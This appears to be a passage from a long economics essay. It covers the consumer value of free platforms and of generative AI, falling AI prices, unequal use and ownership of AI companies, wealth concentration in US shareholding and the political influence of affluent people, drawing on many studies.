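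These totals are rough. Multiplying the median by the number of users undercounts if a few people value a service very highly. Five users with values of $5, $15, $31, $90 and $200 have a total of $341, but five times the median is $155. Multiplying one month's value by twelve could err in either direction. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think it may slightly undercount, because people in an earlier experiment wanted more than twelve times as much for a year. *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025) gives a reason to expect an overcount, because people who were paid to leave Facebook for a month valued later months of access less.

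### Did poorer people gain more?

People in the poorest areas of each country put about the same dollar value on Facebook as people in the richest areas, and people without a degree valued it about as much as graduates. The value of all ten services together showed no consistent pattern by wealth or education either. The same $372 is 1.9 percent of a $20,000 income but 0.19 percent of a $200,000 income, so poorer users gained more in proportion to their income. A dollar also matters more to a poorer person, so the gain in well-being favoured the poor even more.

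The finding is based on an absence of differences, which poor data can also produce. The researchers did not know users' incomes, so they guessed where each user lived and used an estimate of the area's wealth. They acknowledge that errors in this estimate could hide a real relationship.

The comparison between countries is less secure. When countries with more Facebook users counted for more, the value of the ten services relative to GDP per person was 2.1 percentage points lower for each additional $10,000 of GDP per person. When every country counted equally, it was 1.1 points lower, a difference that could more easily have been due to chance. The median value of Facebook was $57 a month in Norway and $11 in Romania. Norway's GDP per person was also about five times Romania's, so Facebook was worth about the same share of income in both. None of the 13 countries is among the world's poorest,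 and people with no internet access gained nothing directly.

A rough calculation shows how much this could change the picture of inequality. If everyone receives the same extra amount, then

new Gini = old Gini ÷ (1 + extra amount ÷ average consumption)

The official Gini for American consumption is about 0.32. Free services worth 6 percent of average consumption to everyone would lower it to about 0.30. That drop is more than half the size of the rise from 0.23 to 0.26 that Krueger and Perri measured between 1980 and 2003. Free services could therefore plausibly have offset much of a generation's growth in consumption inequality, if people value them as highly as the experiments suggest. Four of the study's eight authors worked for Meta, which owns Facebook, and another had worked there during the research. Their ties to Meta are a reason for some caution, though only Meta could have checked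 who really stayed off Facebook.

### Services that users would rather nobody had

People might demand money to leave a social network and still wish it didn't exist. A student whose friends arrange everything on Instagram would miss their plans if she left alone, but if everyone left, her friends would arrange things some other way. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) calls this a product market trap and tests for it with American college students. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports the results, which cover more than 1,000 students and four weeks without each platform.

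| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| A user quits alone | wants $55 | wants $47 |
| A user quits while others on campus are also asked to | wants $39 | wants $37 |
| Everyone on campus quits, according to users | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |
| Everyone on campus quits, according to users and non-users | would pay $43 | would pay $9 |

The usual way to value TikTok compares having it with being the only one without it. Measured this way, 100 users gain $5,500 from four weeks of TikTok. When the same users value its presence on the whole campus, their answers imply a loss of $2,400. The usual method counts relief from the fear of being left out as a benefit, even though TikTok's popularity causes that fear. It also leaves out non-users, 83 percent of whom would have paid something to get TikTok off their campus.

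The evidence of a trap is strongest for TikTok, but even that evidence is not entirely consistent. About 60 percent of TikTok users put a negative value on having it on campus, while only 33 percent said they would prefer a world without it. For Instagram, 46 percent put a negative value on it and 57 percent said they would prefer a world without it. Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledge that students at one age and stage of life don't represent everyone who uses social media. Grandparents who use Facebook to see family photographs, for example, may not be in a trap.

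The objection barely applies to search or maps. Only 5 percent of the students wanted a world without Maps, which the researchers included for comparison. In the 13-country study, Facebook ranked above Instagram, TikTok, Twitter and Snapchat, so the five together can account for at most about half of the $2.52 trillion. Even if all five were worth nothing, more than $1 trillion a year would remain. If they did harm, they would widen inequality rather than narrow it, since an equal dollar loss takes a larger share of a poor person's income.

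### What innovators keep

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated how much of the value of new technology goes to the people and firms who introduce it. Faster productivity growth should raise profits if innovators keep most of that value, and mainly lower prices if they keep little. Using American data for 1948 to 2001, he concluded that innovators kept about 2.2 percent of the total value of their innovations and that consumers received nearly all the rest.

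He arrived at this figure by starting with a share of about 7 percent, which competition reduced by about 20 percent a year. Suppose an invention is worth $1 billion a year to society. Its owner makes $70 million in the first year, $56 million in the second and $45 million in the third, as rivals copy it. After twenty years the owner has made about $350 million out of $20 billion, or 1.7 percent. If rivals never caught up, the owner would have made $1.4 billion.

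Platforms may be closer to the case without rivals, because a search engine or social network with many users is hard to displace. Brynjolfsson and colleagues nevertheless consider their results consistent with Nordhaus's. They estimate that Facebook is worth $284 billion a year to users in the 13 countries (elsewhere in the paper, $246 billion) and compare this with Meta's worldwide advertising revenue of $115 billion. The comparison suggests that users gained more than the company. But the revenue covers the whole world and is not profit, so the comparison cannot show whether Meta kept 2 percent of the value or 10 percent.

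Either share would be enough to create enormous fortunes. If companies kept 2.2 percent of the $2.52 trillion that the ten services are worth each year, they would make $55 billion in annual profit. At 20 times annual profit, the companies would be worth $1.1 trillion, and a founder with 6 percent of the shares would have $66 billion. If the companies kept 10 percent, the same founder would have about $300 billion. Users would still receive nine tenths of the value, but it would be spread over hundreds of millions of people.

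### Fortunes from platforms

Sergey Brin, who founded Google with Larry Page, owns about 6 percent of its parent company, Alphabet, according to Fortune (2025). InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian technology site, reported that Forbes estimated his fortune at $225 billion on 1 December 2026. If Google had three billion users, that would equal a single payment of $75 from each. Forbes put Page at $244 billion, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta at $218 billion and Jeff Bezos of Amazon at $377 billion. Together, the four men had about $1.06 trillion, more than a third of the $2.8 trillion held by the world's ten richest people.

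These estimates depend on share prices and can change quickly and by large amounts. Brin gained more than $10 billion in a single day at the end of November, when Alphabet's shares rose by over 5 percent (Kommersant, 2026). A month earlier, a fall in technology shares had taken $273 billion from the leading billionaires within a month, according to *Las 10 personas más ricas del mundo en noviembre de 2026* (Martignoni, 2026). Investors are paying partly for future profit from AI, and wealth that rests on those expected profits is not evidence of what free search earned. Fortune linked the rise in Page's and Brin's wealth in November 2025 to enthusiasm about Gemini 3, Google's AI model at the time.

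Platform founders are also a small part of the world's very rich. The Swiss bank UBS (2026) counted more than 3,000 billionaires with a record $19.7 trillion, of which the four men hold about 5 percent. Its *Billionaire Ambitions Report 2026* attributes over two thirds of the total to people who made their own fortunes, though billionaires with inherited wealth are the fastest-growing group. The richest man, Elon Musk, made most of his $890 billion from cars and rockets. Others in Forbes's top ten owe their money to supermarkets, computers or, in Warren Buffett's case, investing in many kinds of business.

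### Did one cause both?

For a company like Google, the same product made consumption more equal and wealth more concentrated. Serving one more person costs almost nothing, so it is profitable to offer everyone the same search engine, and the advertising income from all of them goes to one set of shareholders. Brin and Page became richer than any shopkeeper could by owning part of one company. Because Americans hold shares so unequally, the other shareholders weren't a cross-section of the public either.

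The larger trends are much harder to attribute to free services. By most estimates, American wealth inequality began to rise around 1980, almost two decades before Google existed. Since 1980, falling interest rates have raised the price of shares and houses, and governments have cut taxes on high incomes and inheritances. Forbes attributes the record number of billionaires on its March 2026 list, more than 3,400, to AI, booming markets and friendly fiscal policy, according to Scripps News (2026). Amazon's profits come largely from selling goods and renting out computers, which are not free. Wealth would probably have become more concentrated even without free search and social media, though with different people at the top.

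The evidence that free digital services equalized consumption is also only partial, because estimates of the effect's size depend on how much people say they would accept to give up a service. And these services did nothing to equalize rent, medical care or schooling, which take up much more of a poor household's budget than text messages ever did.

During this period, people who used free services still had wages, and advertisers paid to reach them because they had money to spend. Google could give search away to a bus driver because he might buy a car. If advanced AI took away most people's wages and nothing replaced that income, advertisers would have much less reason to pay for services that poor people use.

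## How equal access to AI services is, and what AI may not make cheap

More than a billion people now use AI. Most consumer tools remain free or nearly free, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), so chatbots have spread much as search engines did. The economist Paul Krugman argued in autumn 2026 that hardly any of AI's benefits reach ordinary Americans. Smith (2026) disagrees in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, arguing in part that Krugman ignores what people gain as consumers.

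### How fast AI gets cheaper

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 percent on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. The decline is fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to about 5-fold a year two years later.

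Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower fall in prices using an index like those official statisticians build. Adjusted for quality, list prices per token (a chunk of text about the size of a short word) fell about 40 percent a year from January 2025 to July 2026. AI work that costs $100 would cost about $60 a year later on Zhu's figures and less than $8 on Roodman and Bye's. Much of the gap arises because Roodman and Bye follow a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough, while Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale. Zhu found no clear fall in the price of a completed task, but had too little data to test Roodman and Bye's result.

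*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year, while the cost of running the leading models rose. People who need only last year's quality therefore get the steepest discounts, and poorer users can expect to get what rich users have now, but later. The delay may be short, since Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best downloadable models that run on a home graphics card were a year or less behind the leaders. A year's delay hardly matters to someone who wants help with a tax form, but it could matter a great deal to a securities trader.

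Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that AI companies make large losses, so investors may also be subsidizing part of the fall in prices, and that subsidy could end. But competition is keeping prices down for now. PYMNTS's *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (2026) reports that Google cut its cheapest plan from $7.99 to $4.99 a month in June. In *Competition in Generative AI*, Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) found that the major providers keep only 20 to 45 percent of their paying customers from one year to the next. They expect consumers to receive much of the benefit of AI unless one company pulls far ahead in quality.

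### Who uses AI and who pays for it

About 49 percent of American adults use chatbots, up from 33 percent two years earlier, according to Pew figures in TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026). Richer households use AI more. In a June 2025 Census Bureau survey, described in USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026), 40 percent of households with incomes under $25,000 had used AI in the past two months, compared with 77 percent of those with incomes of $150,000 or more.

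Education makes a larger difference at work. *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (Barr, 2026) cites a Federal Reserve survey in which 43 percent of workers with graduate degrees had used AI in the previous month, compared with 10 percent of those with a high school education or less. Free chatbots cannot close this gap for people whose jobs give them little reason to use them.

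Differences in AI use between richer and poorer parents may pass to their children. *Higher-Income Parents Use AI More* (Diliberti 2026), a survey of about 1,000 American parents and 1,800 teenagers, found that higher-income parents also give their teenagers more encouragement to use AI. Across countries, AI adoption rises strongly with GDP per person, according to AI to ROI's *The 2026 Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index Report*.

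Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, also describes an experiment that suggests wider access to AI could narrow differences in ability. College-educated professionals wrote short reports and analyses, first alone and then with AI. With AI they finished 40 percent faster and the quality of their work rose 18 percent. Those who had done worst without it improved the most. But the experiment included only graduates with access to the tool, so it provides little evidence about people who have neither a degree nor access.

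Egan and colleagues studied card payments by 174 million American consumers and found that only 2.9 percent paid for a major AI service in April 2026, and nearly all of those paid $30 a month or less. People earning over $200,000 were 1.7 times as likely to pay as those earning under $50,000. *Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It* (Illingworth, 2026) reports similar estimates of 2 to 3 percent from two banks.

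If 97 percent of consumers spend nothing on AI subscriptions, the Gini coefficient for that spending is at least 0.97, compared with the 0.75 that Trammell and Patel give for American wealth. But the 0.97 figure measures spending, not access, and card data leave out AI that employers pay for their workers to use.

### What users say it is worth

Consumer surplus gives a better idea of who benefits. In March 2026, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues asked about 1,900 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500 (*What is Generative AI Worth?*, 2026). They estimated an average value of $124.50 a month, but a median of only about $11. Multiplying the average by 115 million users gave $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the figure for July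 2026 at $183 billion, as growth in the number of users since March outweighed a slight fall in the value per user.

The difference between the average and the median shows how unevenly users benefit. Half of them value AI at $11 a month or less, so they account for at most 5 percent of the total value. About 12 percent turned down even $500, and they account for nearly half of the total. American wealth is similarly uneven. According to Barr, the poorer half of households own less than 3 percent of it and the richest tenth own 59 percent.

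But the people who gain most from AI are not necessarily rich. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that how often people used AI best predicted the value they placed on it. Income was only weakly related to how much they valued it, and a college degree made no clear difference.

Suppose each household using AI has one user, who values it at the average of about $1,500 a year. Based on the Census figures, households with incomes of $25,000 would gain an average of about $600, or 2.4 percent of income, while those with incomes of $150,000 would gain about $1,150, or 0.8 percent. Richer households would gain more dollars because more of them use AI, but poorer households would gain about three times as much relative to their income.

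These figures are less reliable than the Facebook estimates from 13 countries, because nobody in this survey had to give anything up. They still suggest that Krugman goes too far. In slides from a talk, Collis estimated that consumers received about 93 percent of the gains from generative AI in 2024, though his comparison, like the one for Facebook, used revenue rather than profit. The typical user still gains only about $140 a year.

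### Twenty dollars against twenty million

Someone who spends $20 a month on AI may use the same model as a firm that spends $20 million a month. If an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, costs $2 an hour to run, the person can buy 10 hours of its work each month and the firm can buy 10 million, about as many hours as 60,000 full-time employees work.

If the price then falls 13-fold, the person gets 130 hours and the firm gets 130 million. Both get more, but the firm still gets a million times as much because their budgets are as unequal as before.

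As with the citizen and the lobbyist who both use AI on the same bill, this gap matters most when the two sides compete, for example when a person and a firm try to persuade a planning office to reject or approve a new warehouse. Economists often describe such contests with a formula from Gordon Tullock:

person's chance of winning = x^r ÷ (x^r + y^r)

where x is the person's effort, y is the firm's, and r measures how much extra effort helps. If r is 1, the person's chance is about one in a million. If extra effort quickly loses its value, so that r is 0.25, the chance is about 3 percent. The price of AI makes no difference in either case, because it changes x and y in the same proportion. The person's best hope is a planning office that decides on the merits and ignores the volume of argument.

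Firms may also get AI that individuals cannot buy. Subscriptions have usage limits, and AI companies keep some of their strongest models for their own staff or for selected customers. Barr worries that workers with the most advanced and expensive models could outcompete workers with basic ones. In one of his scenarios, firms with less access to the best AI also fall steadily further behind.

Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all. In *Our latest work*, Epoch AI reports that none of the six models it tried in November, including the two at the top of its own ranking, met the standard it expects of employees. An hour of an agent's work is therefore not yet worth as much as an hour of a good employee's work.

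But Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion agents soon if they ran on cheap models, or about one for every four people on Earth. Companies with large budgets would control far more than an equal share, however.

### How much of a household budget AI could make cheaper

Household budgets show how widely the benefits of cheap AI could spread. A Bureau of Labor Statistics report by Meyers, Paulin and Thiel gives changes in spending for 2024 for each fifth of households by income. Dividing the dollar changes by the percentage changes gives approximate budgets. The table leaves out gifts, pension contributions and personal insurance, which are mostly not consumption.

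| Category | Lowest-income fifth | Highest-income fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Housing, including utilities and furniture | 44% | 38% |
| Food | 16% | 14% |
| Transport | 15% | 21% |
| Health care | 10% | 9% |
| Entertainment | 4% | 7% |
| Education | 2% | 4% |
| Everything else | 8% | 8% |
| Total spending | about $34,000 | about $118,000 |

AI software that does office work and gives advice would mainly affect health care, entertainment and education, which make up roughly 16 percent of the poorer household's spending and 19 percent of the richer household's. If AI halved their prices, the poorer household would save about 8 percent of its spending, or $2,800, and the richer household about 9 percent, or $11,000. Halving is a generous assumption, because these categories also include medicines, televisions and pet food. Cheaper AI services would therefore make both households better off but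 would not narrow the gap in their spending.

The calculation leaves out the benefit of services that a household could not afford before. A family that never hired a tutor saves no money when tutoring becomes cheap, but it can now get tutoring. Much of AI's benefit so far may be of this kind, since only 4.5 percent of adults in the Census survey said they had used AI instead of hiring a person. The table also leaves out care that governments and employers pay for. If AI makes that care cheaper, households save money only if governments and employers pass on the savings.

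Robots could affect far more of the budget. If they halved the price of everything except housing, the poorer household would save about 28 percent and the richer one about 31 percent. Housing would then take up 61 percent of the poorer household's spending.

### What could stay scarce

Robots might also make it cheaper to build, furnish and maintain houses. But about three fifths of the average household's housing spending goes on shelter, mainly rent and the costs of owning a home. In popular cities, much of that pays for the location. Robots cannot create more land near good schools, although planners could allow taller buildings there.

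Where the supply of homes is fixed, higher rents can absorb what households save on other things. Suppose 101 similar households want to live in a district with 100 flats. Rent rises until one household gives up. If AI saves each household $3,000 a year on tutoring and legal advice, and living in the district matters more to them than anything else they could buy, they will bid up the annual rent by as much as $3,000. The landlords would then collect the savings. If builders could easily add flats, tenants would keep most of the money.

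Some goods are scarce because people value having what others don't. The economist Fred Hirsch called them positional goods in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). If every applicant to a famous university gets an excellent AI tutor, they may all learn more, but the university still admits the same number. Rich parents can also hire human tutors, who may be worth paying for simply because not everyone has one. The same reasoning applies to the best seats at a concert and to some of the human-provided services that Imas expects to grow.

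Computing power has become scarce. Patel said on his podcast that Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, costs more to rent than it did three years ago, even though newer chips are much better. He attributed this to smarter models, which make each hour of a chip's time more valuable. Carollo and colleagues found that prices have also risen for other things data centres need, such as memory chips.

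This is unusual in the history of computing. Moore's law is the long-running trend towards cheaper computing. Trammell offered a pessimistic version, in which the value of a given amount of computation halves every 18 months because people run out of uses for it. Imas replied that AI has created new uses, which push the value back up. Neither knows how long new uses will keep appearing.

Data centres also compete with households for electricity. Utilities and fuel for the home made up 6 percent of the average American household's spending in 2024, and that share could rise if data centres grow faster than power supply. Krugman adds that borrowing costs have risen partly because AI companies are spending so much. If he is right, AI may already be making mortgages more expensive.

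Expensive chips could also lead companies to offer less AI for free. If a bank will pay $10 for an hour of a chip's time, and advertisers will pay $1 to reach the free users the chip could serve in that hour, the chip's owner has a strong reason to tighten free users' limits.

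## Whether ownership of AI is concentrating

American wealth has become more concentrated at the top during the AI boom than at any time since 1989. But the trend began decades before the boom, and rising share prices explain much of the latest increase.

### Why wages could converge while wealth does not

In *AI Adoption and Inequality*, an IMF working paper, Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025) used a survey of 28,588 British workers to study whom AI would affect. About 60 percent of workers at the 90th percentile of income have jobs in which AI could do a large share of the tasks, compared with 15 percent at the 10th percentile. Earlier automation mostly hit low-paid workers. High earners also own the most wealth and keep a larger share of it in stocks and other assets that would gain value if AI raised profits.

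The researchers built a model in which each percentile of income is a sector and workers can't move between sectors. In each one,

wage = (1 − share of tasks done by capital) × sector's share of spending × total output ÷ number of workers

Suppose AI raises capital's share of the tasks in a well-paid job from 40 to 50 percent, and total output grows by 10.6 percent, as it does in the paper's basic scenario. The wage in that job falls by about 8 percent, while the wage in a job that AI hardly touches rises by 10.6 percent, so the wage gap narrows. But firms now want more capital, and because its supply does not fully keep up, the return on each unit rises. The well-paid workers who lost wages own much of that capital.

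In the table of their results, one point is 0.01 on the Gini scale or 1 percent of national income.

| Scenario | Wage Gini | Wealth Gini | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier automation, 1980–2014 | +2.05 | +6.89 | +5.5 |
| AI takes over tasks | −1.73 | +7.18 | +5.5 |
| AI also makes some workers more valuable | −0.22 | +7.16 | +5.5 |
| Firms choose how much AI to adopt | −3.91 | +13.67 | +10.2 |

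The effects are largest in the last scenario because firms save the most by automating the work of highly paid people, so they adopt more AI. Output rises by 20.7 percent and the average wage falls by 0.5 percent.

In the other two AI scenarios, the researchers assumed that capital's share would rise by 5.5 points, as it did in Britain between 1980 and 2014. The wealth Gini then rises by about 7 points whatever happens to wages. The prediction of greater wealth inequality therefore depends mostly on the assumption that income will shift from workers to owners. In the last scenario the model produces that shift itself, but only after the researchers assume that adopting AI will become 80 percent cheaper, as industrial robots did. The model also treats all capital as one pool, so it can't show whether the owners of AI companies would gain more than the owners of other firms.

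In *When AI Levels the Playing Field*, Chen and Meng (2026) assume that AI adds the same amount to everyone's output. If a novice writes 10 reports a week and an expert writes 20, and AI adds 10 to each, the expert goes from writing twice as many as the novice to writing 50 percent more. This fits an experiment they cite, in which AI helped novice customer-support agents resolve 35 percent more problems but did not help the best ones.

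Once skill matters less, a firm's advantage depends more on assets that AI can't supply, such as private data, computing power and established ways of working. In their model,

profit is proportional to (the firm's assets)^e

and fitting the model to published studies gives an e of 0.32 before AI and 0.72 after it. A firm with 100 times its rival's assets would earn 27 times the rival's profit, up from 4 times. The lead would start to feed on itself only if e passed 1.

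The exponent rises only if producing with AI depends more on these assets than ordinary production does. The income Gini rises by 0.005 in Chen and Meng's model, but they chose that number as one of the targets the model had to match, so it isn't a forecast. If good models become a cheap commodity that any firm can run, the exponent falls and AI reduces inequality. The developers might then keep little of the gain, like Nordhaus's innovators. Trammell and Patel add that more of the gain usually goes to the people who own what a new technology works with, as the gains from railways went mostly to people who traded goods.

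### Who owns American shares

The Federal Reserve estimates each quarter who owns America's wealth by combining national totals with a household survey it runs every three years. *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026) reports that the richest 1 percent now own 32.5 percent of this wealth, the most since the records began in 1989, and the bottom half own 2.3 percent. *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the wealth of the top 0.1 percent has more than doubled since 2019, while that of the rest of the top 1 percent grew by 68 percent.

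Rising share prices alone can produce such an increase. Suppose shares make up half of a country's wealth, and the richest 1 percent own half the shares and 15 percent of all other wealth. They then own 32.5 percent of the total. If share prices go up by 20 percent and nothing else changes, they own 34.1 percent.

Trammell and Patel overstate how concentrated shareholding is, but not by enough to undermine their argument. Their figures for 2023 differ from those in *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2024), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's public database, FRED, and from those in its 2026 update.

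| Households by wealth | Trammell and Patel, 2023 | Federal Reserve, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% | 49% |
| Next 9% | 39% | 38% |
| Next 40% | 6% | 12% |
| Bottom half | 1% | 1% |

In the last column, the bottom half's share is FRED's figure for early 2025, 1.0 percent, and the next 9 percent's share is the remainder. Axios' *The rich now own a record share of stocks* (2024) also reported that the top tenth held 93 percent, so Trammell and Patel probably used an earlier version of the Fed's estimates. By early 2026 the top tenth held about 87 percent.

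If everyone within a group owned the same amount, the older figures would give a Gini coefficient of 0.90 and the newer ones 0.87. Ownership within each group is also unequal, so the true coefficient is higher, but "about 0.9" is a safer estimate than Trammell and Patel's "well over 0.9". The Fed counts workplace pensions separately, and many middle-class families hold most of their shares through them.

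Their wealth Gini of 0.75 is harder to check. They first gave 0.83, from a UBS report that is no longer online, but changed it because the gap between the two was so large. The wealth shares Beren reports show only that the coefficient is at least 0.63, so either figure could be right.

### A trend older than chatbots

The richest 1 percent owned 42.7 percent of stocks in 1989 and 52.4 percent in 2019. Their share had fallen to 48.9 percent by the end of 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, and was 49.6 percent in early 2024. International Business Times' *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (2026) reported that it was more than half in October, but it had also been above half from late 2014 to 2021.

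Households between the middle and the top tenth owned 17.2 percent of all shares in 1989 and 11.1 percent at the end of 2019, a decline of about 0.2 percentage points a year. After a small recovery, their portion fell again, from 12.4 percent at the end of 2022 to 11.6 percent in early 2026, or about 0.25 points a year. The decline since ChatGPT appeared has therefore been roughly as fast as the one before 2020.

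In the year to mid-2026, however, the top 1 percent's share of financial assets rose from 35.1 to 36.5 percent, according to FRED's *Share of Financial Assets Held by the Top 1%* (2026). More than half of the increase came in the last quarter. Share prices were rising sharply, and FRED's *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026) shows that the holdings of the next 9 percent grew from $18.9 trillion to $24.0 trillion over the same year. Enthusiasm for AI probably accounts for a good part of these gains, but the Fed's figures don't separate AI companies from the rest.

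Income data also show a long-term shift from labour to capital, at least in American business outside farming. Trammell and Patel note that capital's share there has recently been as high as 44 percent, though it is lower and steadier for the whole economy. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put labour's share in nonfarm business at about 54 percent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its series began in 1947. But most of the decline from the postwar average of about 64 percent happened between 2000 and the early 2010s. In July 2026 Barr still saw little evidence that AI was displacing jobs across the economy, although it may have made it harder for young people to enter some occupations.

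The narrower wage gaps and richer owners that the IMF researchers predict had already appeared without much help from AI. According to Equitable Growth's *U.S. income data for 2024*, wages for the bottom 90 percent of households grew faster between 2019 and 2024 than in the two decades before, while wage growth in the top tenth slowed. Yet the top tenth's share of income rose by 0.4 percentage points, because their interest and dividends grew by nearly 4 percent a year. The same pattern over the next few years would therefore be weak evidence that AI had caused it.

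### Who owns the AI companies

Household surveys are least informative about young private companies. Trammell and Patel calculate that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent today. They use figures for the value of private firms' equity and for corporate assets. If they divided the first by the second, some of the increase may come from investors paying more for the same assets. The measure also includes ordinary family businesses.

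They think firms stay private longer because so much of their value now lies in technology that outsiders find hard to judge. A large investor can afford to examine a firm's technology, but a small saver has to guess and so will pay less for the shares. Publishing the details might help the small saver, but it would also help the firm's competitors.

Savers can own part of a private company indirectly, through funds that hold shares in its listed investors. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its charitable foundation held about 26 percent of the business, Microsoft about 27 percent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47 percent. Later fundraising will have changed these percentages. Microsoft's stake was worth about $135 billion, and all American listed shares were worth well over $60 trillion, so a household with $10,000 in a fund covering the whole US market owned roughly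 $20 of OpenAI through Microsoft.

Ownership of the chipmaker Nvidia, a public company since 1999, is much broader. Jensen Huang, its co-founder and chief executive, owned less than 4 percent in 2025. The fund managers Vanguard and BlackRock together held about a sixth, mostly on behalf of pension savers and other investors. Even so, because Americans hold shares so unequally, the top tenth own most of American savers' stake in Nvidia.

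OpenAI's foundation may spend its profits on the public, so its stake doesn't make any family richer. Trammell and Patel expect foundations and charitable trusts to receive a growing share of income in an automated economy, especially those that spend slowly. That would spread some of the benefits of ownership but leave the decisions with a few trustees.

### Votes without profits

At Alphabet, Google's parent company, shareholders' voting power can differ greatly from their share of the profits. The company has three classes of shares, all with the same claim on profits. Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares ten, and Class C shares none. Larry Page and Sergey Brin own most of Class B, which doesn't trade on the stock market.

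Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold about 51 percent of the votes at Alphabet but are entitled to only about 12 percent of its profits. Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares carry ten, and Class C shares carry none. Out of every 100 shares, roughly 48 are Class A, 7 are Class B and 45 are Class C, which makes 118 votes in total. Page and Brin own about 6 of the Class B shares, which give them 60 of those votes. Their 12 percent of the profits also counts their Class C shares.

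If Page and Brin gave away all their Class C shares, their claim on Alphabet's profits would halve, but they would keep 51 percent of the votes. If a government instead bought every share the two founders don't own and divided them equally among all citizens, about 88 percent of the profits would go to the public in equal amounts. Page and Brin could still outvote everyone else in board elections, and through the board they could decide which models the company builds and who gets to use them.

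OpenAI separates ownership from control in a different way. Its foundation appoints the whole board of the business, although it owned only about a quarter of it after the restructuring. At Nvidia, the separation gives power to fund managers, who usually cast the votes attached to their customers' shares. A pension saver can therefore receive a reasonable share of an AI company's profits and have almost no say in what it does.

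### What could slow concentration

Barr describes one future in which AI becomes a cheap commodity and another in which a few firms dominate. Data and computing power favour the largest developers, and AI can also help its owner build the next model, which Barr thinks could give the leaders an unprecedented advantage. But customers switch providers easily, prices are falling quickly, and downloadable models trail the leading ones by about a year or less. If that continues, Chen and Meng's condition for AI to concentrate profits may not hold.

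Competition between AI companies lowers the value of their shares but doesn't change who owns them. If a price war halved the industry's profits, users would gain and shareholders would lose, but the richest tenth would still own most of the shares. Lower profits would, however, limit how large the biggest fortunes became. Some of the lost profit might go to the owners of chips and data centres while computing power stays scarce.

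New stock market listings would let ordinary savers buy in, though usually after much of the growth. Suppose a company grows from $1 billion to $1 trillion while private, then lists and doubles again. Ignoring later share issues, the stake of an investor who bought in at $1 billion has grown 2,000-fold, while a saver who bought at the listing has doubled their money. If ownership of the new company came to match that of other American shares, the richest 1 percent would own about half of it. Trammell and Patel add that companies have less reason to list in a very unequal economy, because small savers have so little money to invest.

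The Fed's latest figures stop in June, before the fall in technology stocks in autumn 2026. Earlier crashes suggest that the fall will lower concentration for some years before the rise resumes. After the dot-com bubble burst, the richest 1 percent's share of all stocks fell from 45.2 percent in early 2000 to 39.3 percent in the third quarter of 2001, but it was back above 49 percent by 2007. The financial crisis cut it to 45.9 percent, and it took until late 2013 to recover.

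A fall in share prices also does not change who controls a company. Page and Brin would have just over half of Alphabet's votes whether it was worth $4 trillion or $1 trillion.

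## Whether wealth and comfort decide who has a political say

Larry Page and Sergey Brin can together outvote all the other shareholders of Alphabet, but in an American election each of them has one vote. Political scientists have tried to measure how much political influence wealth adds beyond that vote. They can't directly study what happens to people who live well when nobody needs their work, because no whole country has been in that position. The nearest examples are countries that live on oil revenue.

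### Whose opinions become law

Gilens and Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) is the best-known evidence that American policy follows the rich. They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking Americans whether they favoured a particular change in federal policy. For each question, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and people at the 90th percentile of income, counted the powerful interest groups on each side, and checked whether the government made the change within four years.

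When Gilens and Page tested each group separately, the opinions of average citizens predicted policy fairly well, with a coefficient of 0.64, compared with 0.81 for the affluent and 0.59 for interest groups. When they put all three groups into one statistical model, the coefficient was 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups, but only 0.03 for average citizens, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In that model, a policy change had an 18 percent chance of being adopted if one in five affluent people favoured it, and a 45 percent chance if four in five did. The chance stayed near 30 percent whatever average citizens wanted. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens often get their way, but only because affluent people want the same things.

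Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, used the same data to count how often each group got its way. Majorities of the middle and the rich agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 policies, or 89.6 percent. On the other 185, the rich got their way 98 times and the middle 87 times, a difference that could easily be chance. But the rich had an edge in getting new laws passed. Changes that only the rich majority supported were adopted 37 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for changes that only the middle majority supported.

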